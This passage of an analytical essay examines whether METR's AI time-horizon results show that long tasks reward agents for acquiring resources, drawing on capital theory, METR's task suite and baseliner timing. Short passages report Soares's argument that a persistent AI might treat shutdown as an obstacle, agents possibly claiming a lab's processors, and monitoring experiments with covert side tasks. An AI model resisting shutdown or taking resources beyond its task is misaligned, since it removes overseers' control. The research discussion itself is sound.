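However, the theorem's standard model assumes that goods produce more goods, that doubling all the inputs doubles all the outputs, and that every scarce good can be produced. It also assumes that production possibilities stay the same over time, although Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, investigated how much of the theory survives if they change. An agent with a fixed allowance of computing power, no money and no way of getting more of either has no comparable path of growth. If the two mixes in the example both grew by 2%, the detour would never be worthwhile, even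 over a thousand years.

The planner wants large stocks at the end, so accumulation is part of the goal, whereas most tasks give no credit for leftover tools. Economists have also proved versions of the theorem for reaching a target in the shortest possible time, which is closer to how a worker approaches a task. In versions where people consume goods along the way and discount the future, early proofs needed a discount factor close to 1, so patience matters again.

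These models describe whole economies, so they apply to AI tasks only by analogy. By that analogy, extra time favours accumulation if the task environment lets an agent use its means to produce more means. The time a human takes to complete the task does not indicate whether the environment allows this.

### Time as a poor measure of reliance on capital

Economists once hoped to use time much as the second premise does. Some early theories of capital treated production as more capital-intensive when it was more "roundabout", meaning that more time passed between the work and the finished product. A lower interest rate makes waiting cheaper, so producers were expected to switch to more roundabout methods as rates fell. *A Summing Up* (Samuelson, 1966) uses a simple example to show that this need not happen.

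*Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) describes two ways to make a unit of champagne from free grapes. The brandy method takes two periods. Seven units of labour at the start make brandy, which then becomes champagne. The wine method takes three periods. Two units of labour at the start make grape juice, the juice ripens into wine, and six more units of labour are spent shaking the wine in the last period.

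Each unit of labour costs the same, and its cost grows at the interest rate r, per period, until the champagne is ready. The costs are:

- Brandy: 7(1 + r)²
- Wine: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

Setting the two equal and dividing by 1 + r gives 2(1 + r)² − 7(1 + r) + 6 = 0, so they are equal at interest rates of 50% and 100%. An interest rate of r corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + r), so the table can also be read as a comparison of more and less patient producers.

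| Interest rate | Discount factor | Cost of brandy method | Cost of wine method | Cheaper method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 8 | Brandy |
| 20% | 0.83 | 10.08 | 10.66 | Brandy |
| 50% | 0.67 | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 0.57 | 21.44 | 21.22 | Wine |
| 100% | 0.50 | 28 | 28 | Equal |
| 150% | 0.40 | 43.75 | 46.25 | Brandy |

At very low rates, interest hardly matters and the brandy method is cheaper because it needs less labour. At intermediate rates, the wine method is cheaper. At very high rates, the brandy method is cheaper again, because interest on the two early units of labour makes the wine method expensive. Economists call this return to an earlier method reswitching.

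The wine method takes three periods from start to finish and the brandy method takes two, but labour waits only 1.5 periods on average in the wine method, compared with two in the brandy method. Which method is more roundabout therefore depends on the measure. As producers become more patient, they switch to the wine method and then switch back. You can't predict which method they will prefer from a single figure for time, whether it measures the whole process or the average wait.

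Human completion time is a single figure of this kind. It totals the hours of work but leaves out when each hour has to happen and how much earlier work helps later work. The parallel with AI tasks is again an analogy, because Samuelson compared two ways of making the same product, while a time-horizon study compares different tasks.

Reswitching also seems to be rare. Han looked for it in 32 tables of how industries in nine countries used one another's products. He treated each table as a set of production techniques, compared the 496 pairs, and found reswitching in only one. Samuelson suspected that a modern economy has so many techniques that it usually behaves much as the older theory predicted. The example therefore refutes a universal rule but not a strong general tendency. Likewise, whether longer AI tasks tend to reward accumulation depends on the tasks that exist, so one example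 can't settle it.

Mises Daily's *The Reswitching Question* defends the older theory by interpreting the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk as claiming only that producers with more time can generally make more with the same labour and materials, if they choose their methods well. That is plausible, since producers can always ignore extra time. But the claim is about the time a producer is allowed, whereas human completion time is the time a task takes. A worker given a month for a one-day job has 29 spare days in which to build tools, but if the work itself takes a month, the worker has no spare time unless the tools shorten the job.

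### Do long tasks require an AI that "wants" things?

A different argument starts from the agent's abilities instead of its environment. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that weakness at long tasks and a lack of apparent desires were "more-or-less the same fact". He was responding to people who had concluded from language models that capable AI need not pursue goals.

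He uses "wanting" for a pattern of behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate because it finds a way to win however its opponent plays. A blender does not want to blend apples, but people would have reason to describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

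The argument is roughly that long real-world tasks bring surprises, so no one can write out a complete plan beforehand. An agent that drifted towards a new target after each surprise would rarely finish. To succeed reliably, it must keep finding ways back to the same target, which is what wanting means here. Soares adds that the target need not be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having many surviving descendants, but they ended up wanting things like good food and friendship, and later invented birth control. An AI that is very good at overcoming obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

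Even if the argument is right, persistence is different from accumulation. A worker on task A might overcome a problem at each of its 24 steps without ever gaining anything by acquiring tools. Persistence makes accumulation more likely only where the lack of some resource is the obstacle, or where having more of it would help with many obstacles at once.

Critics questioned whether this sense of "wanting" is the one that matters. A language model will suggest ways around the obstacles to whatever goal it is asked about, so its apparent desires change with its instructions. Arguments that AI will be dangerous usually rest on the assumption that people can't control what it wants, and the ability to overcome obstacles on request doesn't establish that. A defender of Soares replied that an AI that wants whatever its instructions specify still wants things, and that whether people can control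 those wants is a separate question. On that reading, success at long tasks would not by itself show that people can't control what an AI wants.

Soares had also argued that an AI could not hand over a plan for a long project and leave people to carry it out. Even in chess, a plan that covered every possible reply would be far too large to write down, so the reasoning has to continue as events happen. Critics accepted this but saw no need for the system to care about the final outcome, since people can ask it for a good next action each time something happens, much as in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example. A developer could train an AI for six-month projects by having people review an hour of its work at a time. Such an AI might aim only to satisfy the reviewer, although this kind of training could also make it worse at the project.

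Another complaint was that Soares's claim made no clear predictions. In 2023 he could cite large, novel engineering projects as something AI did badly, but the best models can now manage tasks that take a person about a week. Evidence that agents at this level pursue unassigned goals across many different tasks would support his claim, while a continued lack of stable goals beyond their instructions would count against its stronger versions.

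A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted its central connection, since people who want AI to complete long projects on its own are asking for the trait that worries others. The reviewer described three ways this could still turn out well. An AI might want to act honestly and helpfully more than it wants to finish a project. Its persistence might not extend to resisting its developers. Or people might decline to build fully autonomous systems and keep making the important decisions themselves.

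The objection most relevant to accumulation is that the thesis of instrumental convergence depends on a particular choice of examples. People reach it by imagining agents that single-mindedly pursue some goal and working out what most of them would do. They could instead start with useful jobs, such as building a stadium, and suppose only that an AI completes them. Behavior that is typical of goal-driven agents may be rare among systems that do useful work, so completing a long job is not enough to show that an AI is an agent of that kind.

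Turner and colleagues also begin with possible goals, since their results count every reshuffling of the rewards equally. They recognise that developers don't choose goals this way and usually try to specify good ones. An AI that builds a stadium will have to acquire land, materials and labour. It would have a reason to acquire more than the stadium requires only if the extra helped it finish the stadium, or if it had a further goal that the stadium did not satisfy.

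## What kinds of work fill the long tasks in METR's suite?

Most of METR's long tasks are software jobs that one person can do at a computer with what the task supplies. Some still reward early investment, though usually in small tools. Completing them therefore shows less skill at acquiring resources than completing a project like a stadium, which requires buying land and hiring workers.

### Where the tasks come from

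Kwa and colleagues assembled their first 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human completion time | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

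The SWAA tasks make up nearly two-fifths of the total. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023. None can contain an accumulation opportunity, because each is a single step, with no later step that anything the worker acquired could speed up.

RE-Bench supplied half of the 14 tasks in METR's 2025 suite that take humans eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the suite, all from HCAST, and dropped 15 old ones. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and at most seven of them can come from RE-Bench. Most of the others are software engineering tasks. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times above eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably.

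Until recently, the suite had few long tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). By February 2026, even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeeded at so much of it that it was barely useful for comparing them.

### What takes the time

Kwa and colleagues briefly describe five example tasks, ranging from three seconds to eight hours. The descriptions are detailed enough to judge roughly what an early investment could do.

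In the three-second task, find_shell_script, the worker picks out the shell script from four file names. A person either knows the answer or guesses. In wikipedia_research, which takes a minute, the worker looks up simple facts on Wikipedia. The worker learns these facts during the task but uses each one only once, in the answer.

The nine-minute task, oxdna_simple, is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of moving molecules. Much of that time is probably spent learning what the files should contain. Someone who already knew the simulation package would finish sooner, but a newcomer who first studied it properly would have only one bug to fix faster as a result. A faster computer would help only if the worker had to run the simulation repeatedly.

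In munge_data, which takes 56 minutes, the worker writes a script that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from example files. The finished script is a tool, but the task ends as soon as it works, so the worker never uses it. A smaller tool might be worth building along the way, such as a program that lists the differences between the script's output and the examples. If that program takes five minutes to write and saves two minutes at each check, by the third check it has saved more time than it took to write. With ten checks it saves 15 minutes overall, which would cut the task from 56 minutes to 41, a speed-up from investment of about 1.4.

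The eight-hour task, cuda_backtesting, starts with a Python program that tests a trade execution strategy on past data. The worker must make the program about 30 times faster without changing what it does, by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. This involves understanding the existing code, finding the slow parts, rewriting them, and repeatedly checking that the results still match.

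Suppose someone working directly on the task spends four of the eight hours waiting for 24 test runs of ten minutes each. They could instead take half an hour to prepare a small sample of the data on which each run takes one minute. The whole job would then take about 4.9 hours, making it about 1.6 times as fast. The kernels also help with the rest of the job, because speeding up part of the program shortens every later test. In this task, working on the goal therefore partly overlaps with building up the means to reach it.

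But in this example, buying more computers could at most halve the total, because the worker would still have four hours of reading and writing code to do. A good engineer would also probably prepare the small sample without thinking of it as an investment, in which case the recorded eight hours already reflect the time it saves.

None of the five descriptions mentions earning money, gaining access to another system or recruiting anyone. The useful investments are things a programmer can write within the task, and they become worthwhile at around an hour of work.

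### The rule against divisible work

METR deliberately excludes long jobs that anyone could trivially split into independent parts, such as the thousand mathematics problems that count as a one-hour task. It also excludes a search for a few facts hidden in ten million words of text. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 667 hours to read it all, but many people could each read a part, and an AI could make many model calls in parallel.

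The rule makes sense for METR's purpose. A larger set of problems takes longer but isn't harder, and an AI that can solve one of them half the time could solve about half the set. If the set counted as a thousand-hour task, the horizon would mostly measure how long the AI can keep working.

The excluded jobs, however, are some of the most interesting for accumulation. Suppose a worker facing the thousand problems can spend 20 hours recruiting 100 equally good helpers, who then finish the problems in another ten hours. The job takes 30 hours instead of the 1,000 it would take the worker alone, so the investment speeds it up by a factor of about 33. Under METR's rule, the same job enters the data as a one-hour task, which is too short to justify 20 hours of recruiting.

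Extra workers or computing power help most with wide jobs like this, because each addition takes over a share of the work without waiting for anyone else. METR removes such jobs, so extra resources are less useful for the long tasks left in its suite than for long jobs generally. An agent also doesn't need a long time horizon to benefit from extra resources. If it can solve one-hour problems and is given a thousand of them, it has a reason to want a hundred copies of itself.

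The rule only excludes work that splits trivially, so some of the remaining work can still be done in parallel. For example, a program might need eight hours of design and assembly, plus four modules that different people could write in eight hours each. This is a coherent project because the parts have to fit together, and one person would need 40 hours to finish it. With four people writing the modules at the same time, it would take 16 hours, plus the time to find and brief them. An agent that could start copies of itself would have a real accumulation opportunity here, since it could finish up to 2.5 times as fast.

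Some of the most impressive projects completed by AI agents probably have many separable parts, so helpers would speed them up. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a very large game to another platform, jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. Cotra offers them as evidence from outside METR's suite that agents can do more than their measured horizons suggest, at least where the specification is very clear. If agents manage these projects more easily than their horizons predict, part of the reason may be that a project with many separable parts is less demanding than an equally long chain of dependent steps.

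### Eight hours by design

RE-Bench follows Ngo's approach of fixing the time. Its targets are what people achieved in about eight hours, so the eight-hour rating reflects the time limit its designers chose. If they had allowed 16 hours, the same seven tasks would have had higher targets and a 16-hour rating, even though the work, and whatever there was to acquire, would have been the same. Comparing RE-Bench tasks with shorter ones therefore can't show that some new kind of opportunity appears at eight hours.

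A fixed budget also hides the effect of investment. Suppose people have eight hours and make progress at one unit an hour, but can double that rate with a tool that takes two hours to write. People who start on the goal immediately score 8, and those who write the tool first score 12. If half the people do each, the target is 10, and an agent that works at human speed passes only if it builds the tool. Yet the task's recorded length is eight hours whether everyone invests or nobody does. If the task instead had a fixed target of 10, the human times would reflect the difference, because the direct worker would need ten hours and the toolmaker seven.

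METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some evidence of how much a better tool can help with work of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models as an assistant, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

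On those figures, a participant with Opus 4.6 could have spent up to 3.6 hours getting access to Fable 5 and still have reached the same result within the eight hours. So an optimisation task of this length can contain a valuable accumulation opportunity if a better assistant is available. However, METR assigned the models, so the participants didn't have this choice. The study was also a pilot, and the 4.4 hours count only active working time, so the saving in elapsed time may have been different.

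Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the time-horizon paper, argues that managing time and compute does help on long optimisation tasks. If each training run takes 30 minutes, a researcher with eight hours can try 16 ideas. The same researcher could instead spend the first hour on a reduced version of the experiment that runs in five minutes, try 72 ideas over the next six hours, and keep the last hour for two full-sized runs of the best ones. The gain in results is smaller than the increase in ideas tried, because some ideas that work in the small experiment fail in the large one, and because improvements usually get harder to find as the obvious ones run out. But a researcher who never considers how to use the time and compute will probably do worse.

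The best argument for treating the suite as evidence about accumulation is that, across the suite as a whole, longer tasks very likely offer more opportunities for it. The shortest tasks are single steps where preparation doesn't help, while the longest include optimisation problems where an early hour of preparation can save several hours later.

Much of that association, however, comes from how METR put the suite together. It took its shortest tasks from a source with only single-step tasks and many of its early long tasks from one with only research engineering, so the kind of work changes along with the length. Kwa and colleagues found that their curve fitted fairly well overall but that success rates jumped at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, which hints at this effect. An association that comes from switching sources gives little reason to expect a 40-hour task to offer more than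 an eight-hour one.

Managing an allowance also differs from enlarging it. The researcher with the reduced experiment gets more out of the same processors but doesn't end up with more of them. Skill at this kind of planning may well carry over to acquiring resources, since both involve giving up progress now for faster progress later. But an agent can be very good at managing an allowance without ever having tried to enlarge it.

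### Tidy tasks

Kwa and colleagues at METR acknowledge that their tasks are generally cleaner than realistic ones, which often involve other agents, limited resources, changing environments and a need for high reliability, and which rarely have automatic scoring. Exceptions include five tasks in which the worker has to write code that will withstand an adversary.

METR scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that tend to separate hard real-world work from test tasks. These include whether resources are limited, whether the environment changes while the agent is working, and whether the situation is novel.

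These features do not necessarily create opportunities for accumulation. Limited resources give an agent a reason to acquire more only if more is available. If a task allows five experiments and no way to get more, the agent can only choose those five carefully. A changing environment can create new opportunities, but it can also make a tool useless before the agent has recovered the time spent on it. Novelty makes existing tools less likely to fit, which may favour building new ones or learning more before starting.

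Kwa and colleagues found that among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Human completion time therefore doesn't capture everything that affects whether agents succeed. We can't tell from this result whether accumulation is one of the missing factors, because the messiness score combines 16 features and most of the penalty might come from features unrelated to acquiring means.

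Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. That counts against the idea that agents have improved only at tidy tasks. If some of the messier tasks reward accumulation, agents have probably been improving at those too.

The researchers also read through a sample of failed attempts by two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1. They put almost all of the failures into four categories:

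| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

A failure to invest would probably be classed as poor planning or choice of tools, which accounts for ten of the 63 attempts. No category covers agents that ran short of something they could have acquired. This is weak evidence, since a reader of a transcript may not notice a tool the agent never thought to build, and today's models fail for different reasons. Still, most of these attempts seem to have failed because of errors and failures to persist, which fits METR's view that a longer horizon largely reflects an ability to keep a sequence of actions going.

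Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out relevant information. Information is a kind of means, so tasks that require seeking it do test a form of acquisition. The form is modest because the agent is usually looking for something specific that the task requires, and it can stop once it has found it.

According to METR, none of the tasks in its suite involves back-and-forth with a human, which makes the meaning of a three-year horizon unclear. Such a horizon might mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. This also matters for accumulation, because the tasks leave out two of the most common ways people get resources: asking a manager for a larger budget and persuading a colleague to take on part of the work.

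The way METR runs the tasks also limits what they can contain. In theory, the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate a model should take about a day. This rules out a task in which an agent builds up a business over several weeks of real time, unless a simulation compresses the weeks. METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out might fail at something it could otherwise do. But an agent with enough tokens has less need to find a way of getting more.

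Automatic scoring works best when the agent has to produce something definite, such as a program that passes its tests. An agent gets no extra credit for finishing with more computing power or better access than it started with. METR could build tasks around such gains, but its note describes creating tasks and timing humans on them as already very expensive. According to the note, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. The suite's long tasks are therefore ones that are practical to build and grade, and that lie just beyond the abilities of current models.

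To study agents that do more than their task requires, METR adds the extra aim itself. In monitoring experiments that METR summarised in early 2026, agents attempted specially written side tasks alongside ordinary HCAST tasks while a second model tried to catch them. METR was also exploring ways to measure how AI systems are likely to behave, whereas a time horizon measures what they are able to do. Even if every long task in the suite rewarded acquiring resources, success would show only that an agent can acquire them when the task calls for it, not how often it does so elsewhere.

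### The tasks of November 2026

The update by Kinniment and colleagues concentrates on abilities relevant to AI research and development, which, according to its title, are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

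In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Early investment could plausibly help with designing an evaluation. A designer might first build a quick way to try draft questions on several models, then use it to discard the ones that every model answers correctly. More computing power would allow more trials, but a designer with poor judgement might use it to produce a larger number of useless evaluations. METR's researchers were judging usefulness, and running many trials doesn't settle whether an evaluation measures anything worth knowing.

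Scoring philosophical arguments gives a worker even less to build. The worker might write down a set of standards and apply them to every argument, much as the worker in a chain of similar steps writes one tool and reuses it. The standards would save time, but they would improve the scoring only if they were good, and judging whether they are good takes the same skill as scoring the arguments.

So open-endedness and accumulation are separate. An open-ended task has no obvious end point, so, as in RE-Bench, extra effort goes into improving the result. The worker can therefore benefit more from an investment such as a good tool, because they can keep using it until the budget runs out. But whether there is anything to invest in still depends on what the task lets the worker acquire.

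The move towards AI research may matter more than the move towards open-ended work. Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI research, and a team with twice as much can run twice as many experiments. Of the fields METR's tasks cover, this is probably the one most likely to give an agent good reason to acquire resources early. A test environment with a fixed set of processors removes that reason, however long the task is, but an agent working inside a real laboratory might find processors it could claim.

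Models' weakness at judgement may also limit how well they accumulate. According to the article, reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Deciding to spend the first week of a project on better equipment often poses the same problem, because the equipment's value becomes clear only much later and depends on work that nobody has yet done. Agents may therefore learn to complete long, well-specified jobs some time before they learn which investments are worth making at the start of a vaguer one.

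## Whose time is counted, and how much of it goes on building up knowledge?

People accumulate knowledge on almost every task. Someone fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program first has to learn how the program works, and the time spent learning counts towards the human completion time. Since knowledge is a kind of means, human completion times already include some accumulation, and the amount depends on whom METR times.

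Kwa and colleagues use the word "context" for information that experienced employees rely on but that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts lack. The maintainer of a software package may guess a bug's cause from similar past bugs, and may know where in the code to look and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designs its tasks to need little context.

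### The pull-request experiment

To test its method on real work, METR took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories. An issue is a request for a change, and a programmer answers it with a pull request, a set of edits for someone to review before merging. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks.

The repository's maintainers recorded how long each task took them, and METR reports times for outside baseliners on four of the six tasks. Three models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) attempted each task five to 12 times. Maintainers graded the results as they would any pull request. Work they could merge unchanged scored 1, work with trivial faults 0.75, work that needed minor changes first 0.25, and work that needed a fundamental rewrite 0.

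| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Baseliner (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Baseliner's grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair a plotting step that failed with a missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

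Kwa and colleagues conclude that baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. That range comes from only four attempts. Two of them earned full marks, one on a slightly different version of the task, and the 113-minute attempt still needed work when it ended.

The extra time varies much less than the ratio does. It was between 64 and 93 minutes whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20, as if each newcomer needed about 80 minutes to get oriented, whatever the task. For longer tasks, it matters whether the ratio or the extra time stays constant. The first half of the split issue took a maintainer 235 minutes. A baseliner would need 39 hours if outsiders always take ten times as long, but just over five hours if they always take 80 minutes more. METR reports no baseliner time for it, and four attempts are too few to tell which pattern holds.

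A second check gives weak evidence that learning the code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from public software projects, each with an estimate of how long the fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. If this pattern holds, learning the code is a smaller share of a long fix than of a short one, although bigger projects presumably contain more to learn.

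The agents' results matched baseliner time more closely than maintainer time. The table shows what the logistic formula gives for the same four tasks, using a β of 0.86 and the horizons of 9, 29 and 39 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured for these models.

| Model | Predicted success from maintainer time | Predicted success from baseliner time | Average grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
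| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The comparison is rough because grades include partial credit. Still, the success rates predicted from maintainer time are two to six times the models' actual rates. A maintainer added comments to the ten files in under five minutes, but no model completed that task in about 30 runs.

But baseliners often didn't know the repository's tools and methods, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking versions of data), while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Baseliner time was a fair guide to how hard these tasks were for a model, even though baseliners spent much of that time learning things the models already knew.

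### One fix, two lengths

Suppose a maintainer can fix a certain bug in one hour. A baseliner needs nine hours to learn how the program works and then makes the same fix in one hour. The fix counts as a one-hour task if METR times the maintainer and a ten-hour task if METR times the baseliner. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 has a predicted chance of success of 64% if the task is counted as one hour and 20% if it is counted as ten.

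Suppose a baseliner who skipped the studying and worked by trial and error would need 25 hours. Studying first then gives the baseliner a speed-up from investment of 2.5. The maintainer has nothing left to learn, so the speed-up is 1. The same fix offers an accumulation opportunity to the baseliner but not to the maintainer, so we can't tell whether the opportunity exists from the task's length or any other property of the task alone.

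The baseliner's knowledge is also useful afterwards. If the program has ten such bugs, the baseliner can fix them all in 19 hours, or 1.9 hours each. In a comment on METR's paper, Samuel Albanie attributes the roughly tenfold gap between baseliners and maintainers mainly to the fact that the maintainers had done their learning earlier and used it across many jobs, while the baseliners had to do theirs during a single task. Albanie adds that other things contribute, since METR presumably hired its staff partly for their skill at such work.

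Human completion time leaves out anything a person learned before the clock started. Daniel Filan raised this with METR's David Rein in episode 47 of AXRP, Filan's podcast on AI risk. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. He hoped this would bring the measure closer to the number of actions a task requires, which he admitted was hard to define.

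On that view, learning during a task is mostly a nuisance, and METR tries to limit it by matching baseliners to tasks in their own fields, with only partial success. Researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

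This overhead may help explain why, in Fithian's analysis, going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If half of a ten-minute task is spent reading the instructions, its length is a poor measure of the work itself.

METR's payment scheme probably reduced learning in the data. Baseliners earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times, and they could often earn more by abandoning an unpromising task and starting another. Rein mentioned people failing because they had never used a particular tool. Those who stayed and succeeded probably knew more at the outset, and METR counts only their times. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If METR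 did, the longest human times include less learning than an average baseliner would have needed.

Estimated times also depend on who does the task, because the estimator has to imagine that person. The people who labelled SWE-bench Verified imagined someone who already knew the code. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times, and how much learning those times include depends on whom the estimator imagined.

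### Learning that an agent can skip

Suppose the baseliner spends six of the nine hours of study on publicly documented tools and methods, and three on the program itself. A model that encountered those tools in training can skip the six hours. It still has to learn about the program, but it can read the code in minutes. Inferring nine hours of investment from the ten-hour figure would then be wrong for the agent, which invests hardly any time.

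Rein thinks this is common. He told AXRP that AI systems are far better than people at tasks that seem to require years of study, and compared them to early calculators, which quickly took over arithmetic that had been slow and expensive for humans. The pattern also fits METR's observation that agents take fewer actions than people and look up less. In late 2025 Rein estimated that agents take around 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each one.

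In one small experiment, a task became easier for an AI agent after changes that made people search longer. Kwa and colleagues took a task that asks for a fact from a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and stopped naming the report that contained the answer. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%, over about a hundred runs across the two versions. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", found nothing because the report was called the "ARA report", and guessed. When the question gave no name, it searched more widely.

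Agents can also fail to learn what they need to know. In one task from METR's tests up to early 2025, the instructions pointed to a document about an unfamiliar programming interface, but agents typically guessed at commands first and read the document only after an error. In another task, they tried one text encoding after another and never ran the standard command that would have identified the right one. In both tasks, agents guessed when they could have found out with very little effort. Current models may well do better, but a successful run on such a task doesn't prove that the agent looked up what it needed, since it could have guessed correctly.

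People also carry what they learn into the next job, whereas an agent in METR's tests starts every run afresh. Software developers have begun to make up for this by writing the knowledge down. *Agent READMEs* (2025) studies the files that developers keep in their repositories to give coding agents lasting project information. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows the usual practice of recording refund times in the server's local time zone, although the team had already decided otherwise. A reviewer could correct this every time, or the team could write the decision once into a file that every agent loads. Each completed feature adds to the file, so later agents start with more information about the project.

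This is accumulation in the full sense, and any number of agents can use the file at once, which isn't true of a person's experience. But it happens between tasks, so a time horizon can't measure it. SWE-Bench-CL, a test described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), comes closer to measuring it. The test gives agents a project's issues in the order they arose, so researchers can see whether experience with earlier issues helps with later ones.

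### Means that people are timed without

Learning can make human time overstate how much accumulation an agent has to do. But baseliners work without helpers, copies or extra computing power, so human time understates what an agent could gain with them. METR discarded HCAST attempts in which people had broken the rules by using AI tools, although it allowed such tools on RE-Bench.

These can matter a lot for agents. Albanie points out that agents on RE-Bench did best for a given time budget when researchers split it into several shorter attempts and kept the best result. More attempts would often have been affordable. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of agents with that of a software engineer paid $143.61 an hour, and found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as the human work.

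At that rate, an eight-hour task costs about $1,149 of an engineer's time, enough to pay for ten attempts at a tenth of that price each. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent that fails once at a task is more likely to fail again, and because someone or something has to recognise the correct attempt. But an agent that could check its own work would have good reason to obtain a larger computing budget if it could, and the data would still list the task as eight hours.

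The two errors needn't cancel out, because they involve different resources. Human time includes time spent building up knowledge that an agent may already have, and leaves out compute and copies that an agent may be able to get. Ranking tasks by human time could nearly reverse their ranking by how much an agent would gain from acquiring computing power.

### Why METR chose a month

The best argument for a link between task length and accumulation comes from METR's choice of milestone. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Founding a startup would involve acquiring money and staff. But Ngo was describing an AI that does well at most cognitive tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note that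 their forecast covers only software and research tasks.

The second reason was onboarding, when new employees learn how their workplace operates. New hires start to produce economic value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire context as an employee does and then do work that depends on it.

This is a reasonable argument. A month-long project usually involves much that nobody could have learned beforehand, and a newcomer who refused to spend the first week learning would probably do the remaining weeks badly. An agent that completed many such projects would very likely have to be good at gaining knowledge early and using it later. Among projects that require context, longer ones should involve more of this accumulation.

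The month is a loose threshold, since Kwa and colleagues cite onboarding times from a few weeks to more than a year. It is also based on how long people take. Albanie argues that models take in context much faster than humans, and that agents lack context mainly because nobody gives them the chat threads, emails, plans and past discussions that staff absorb over time. With that material, an agent might gain most of the benefit of onboarding long before its horizon reached a month.

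METR's low-context tasks also test this ability only lightly, so a horizon of 167 hours on them would not show that an agent can learn how an organisation works. Albanie expects horizons to rise faster than METR's trend once tasks are longer, more typical and involve more context. If agents are instead poor at using what they read, as the 2024 models were in METR's repository, their horizons on those tasks would be lower than on the current suite.

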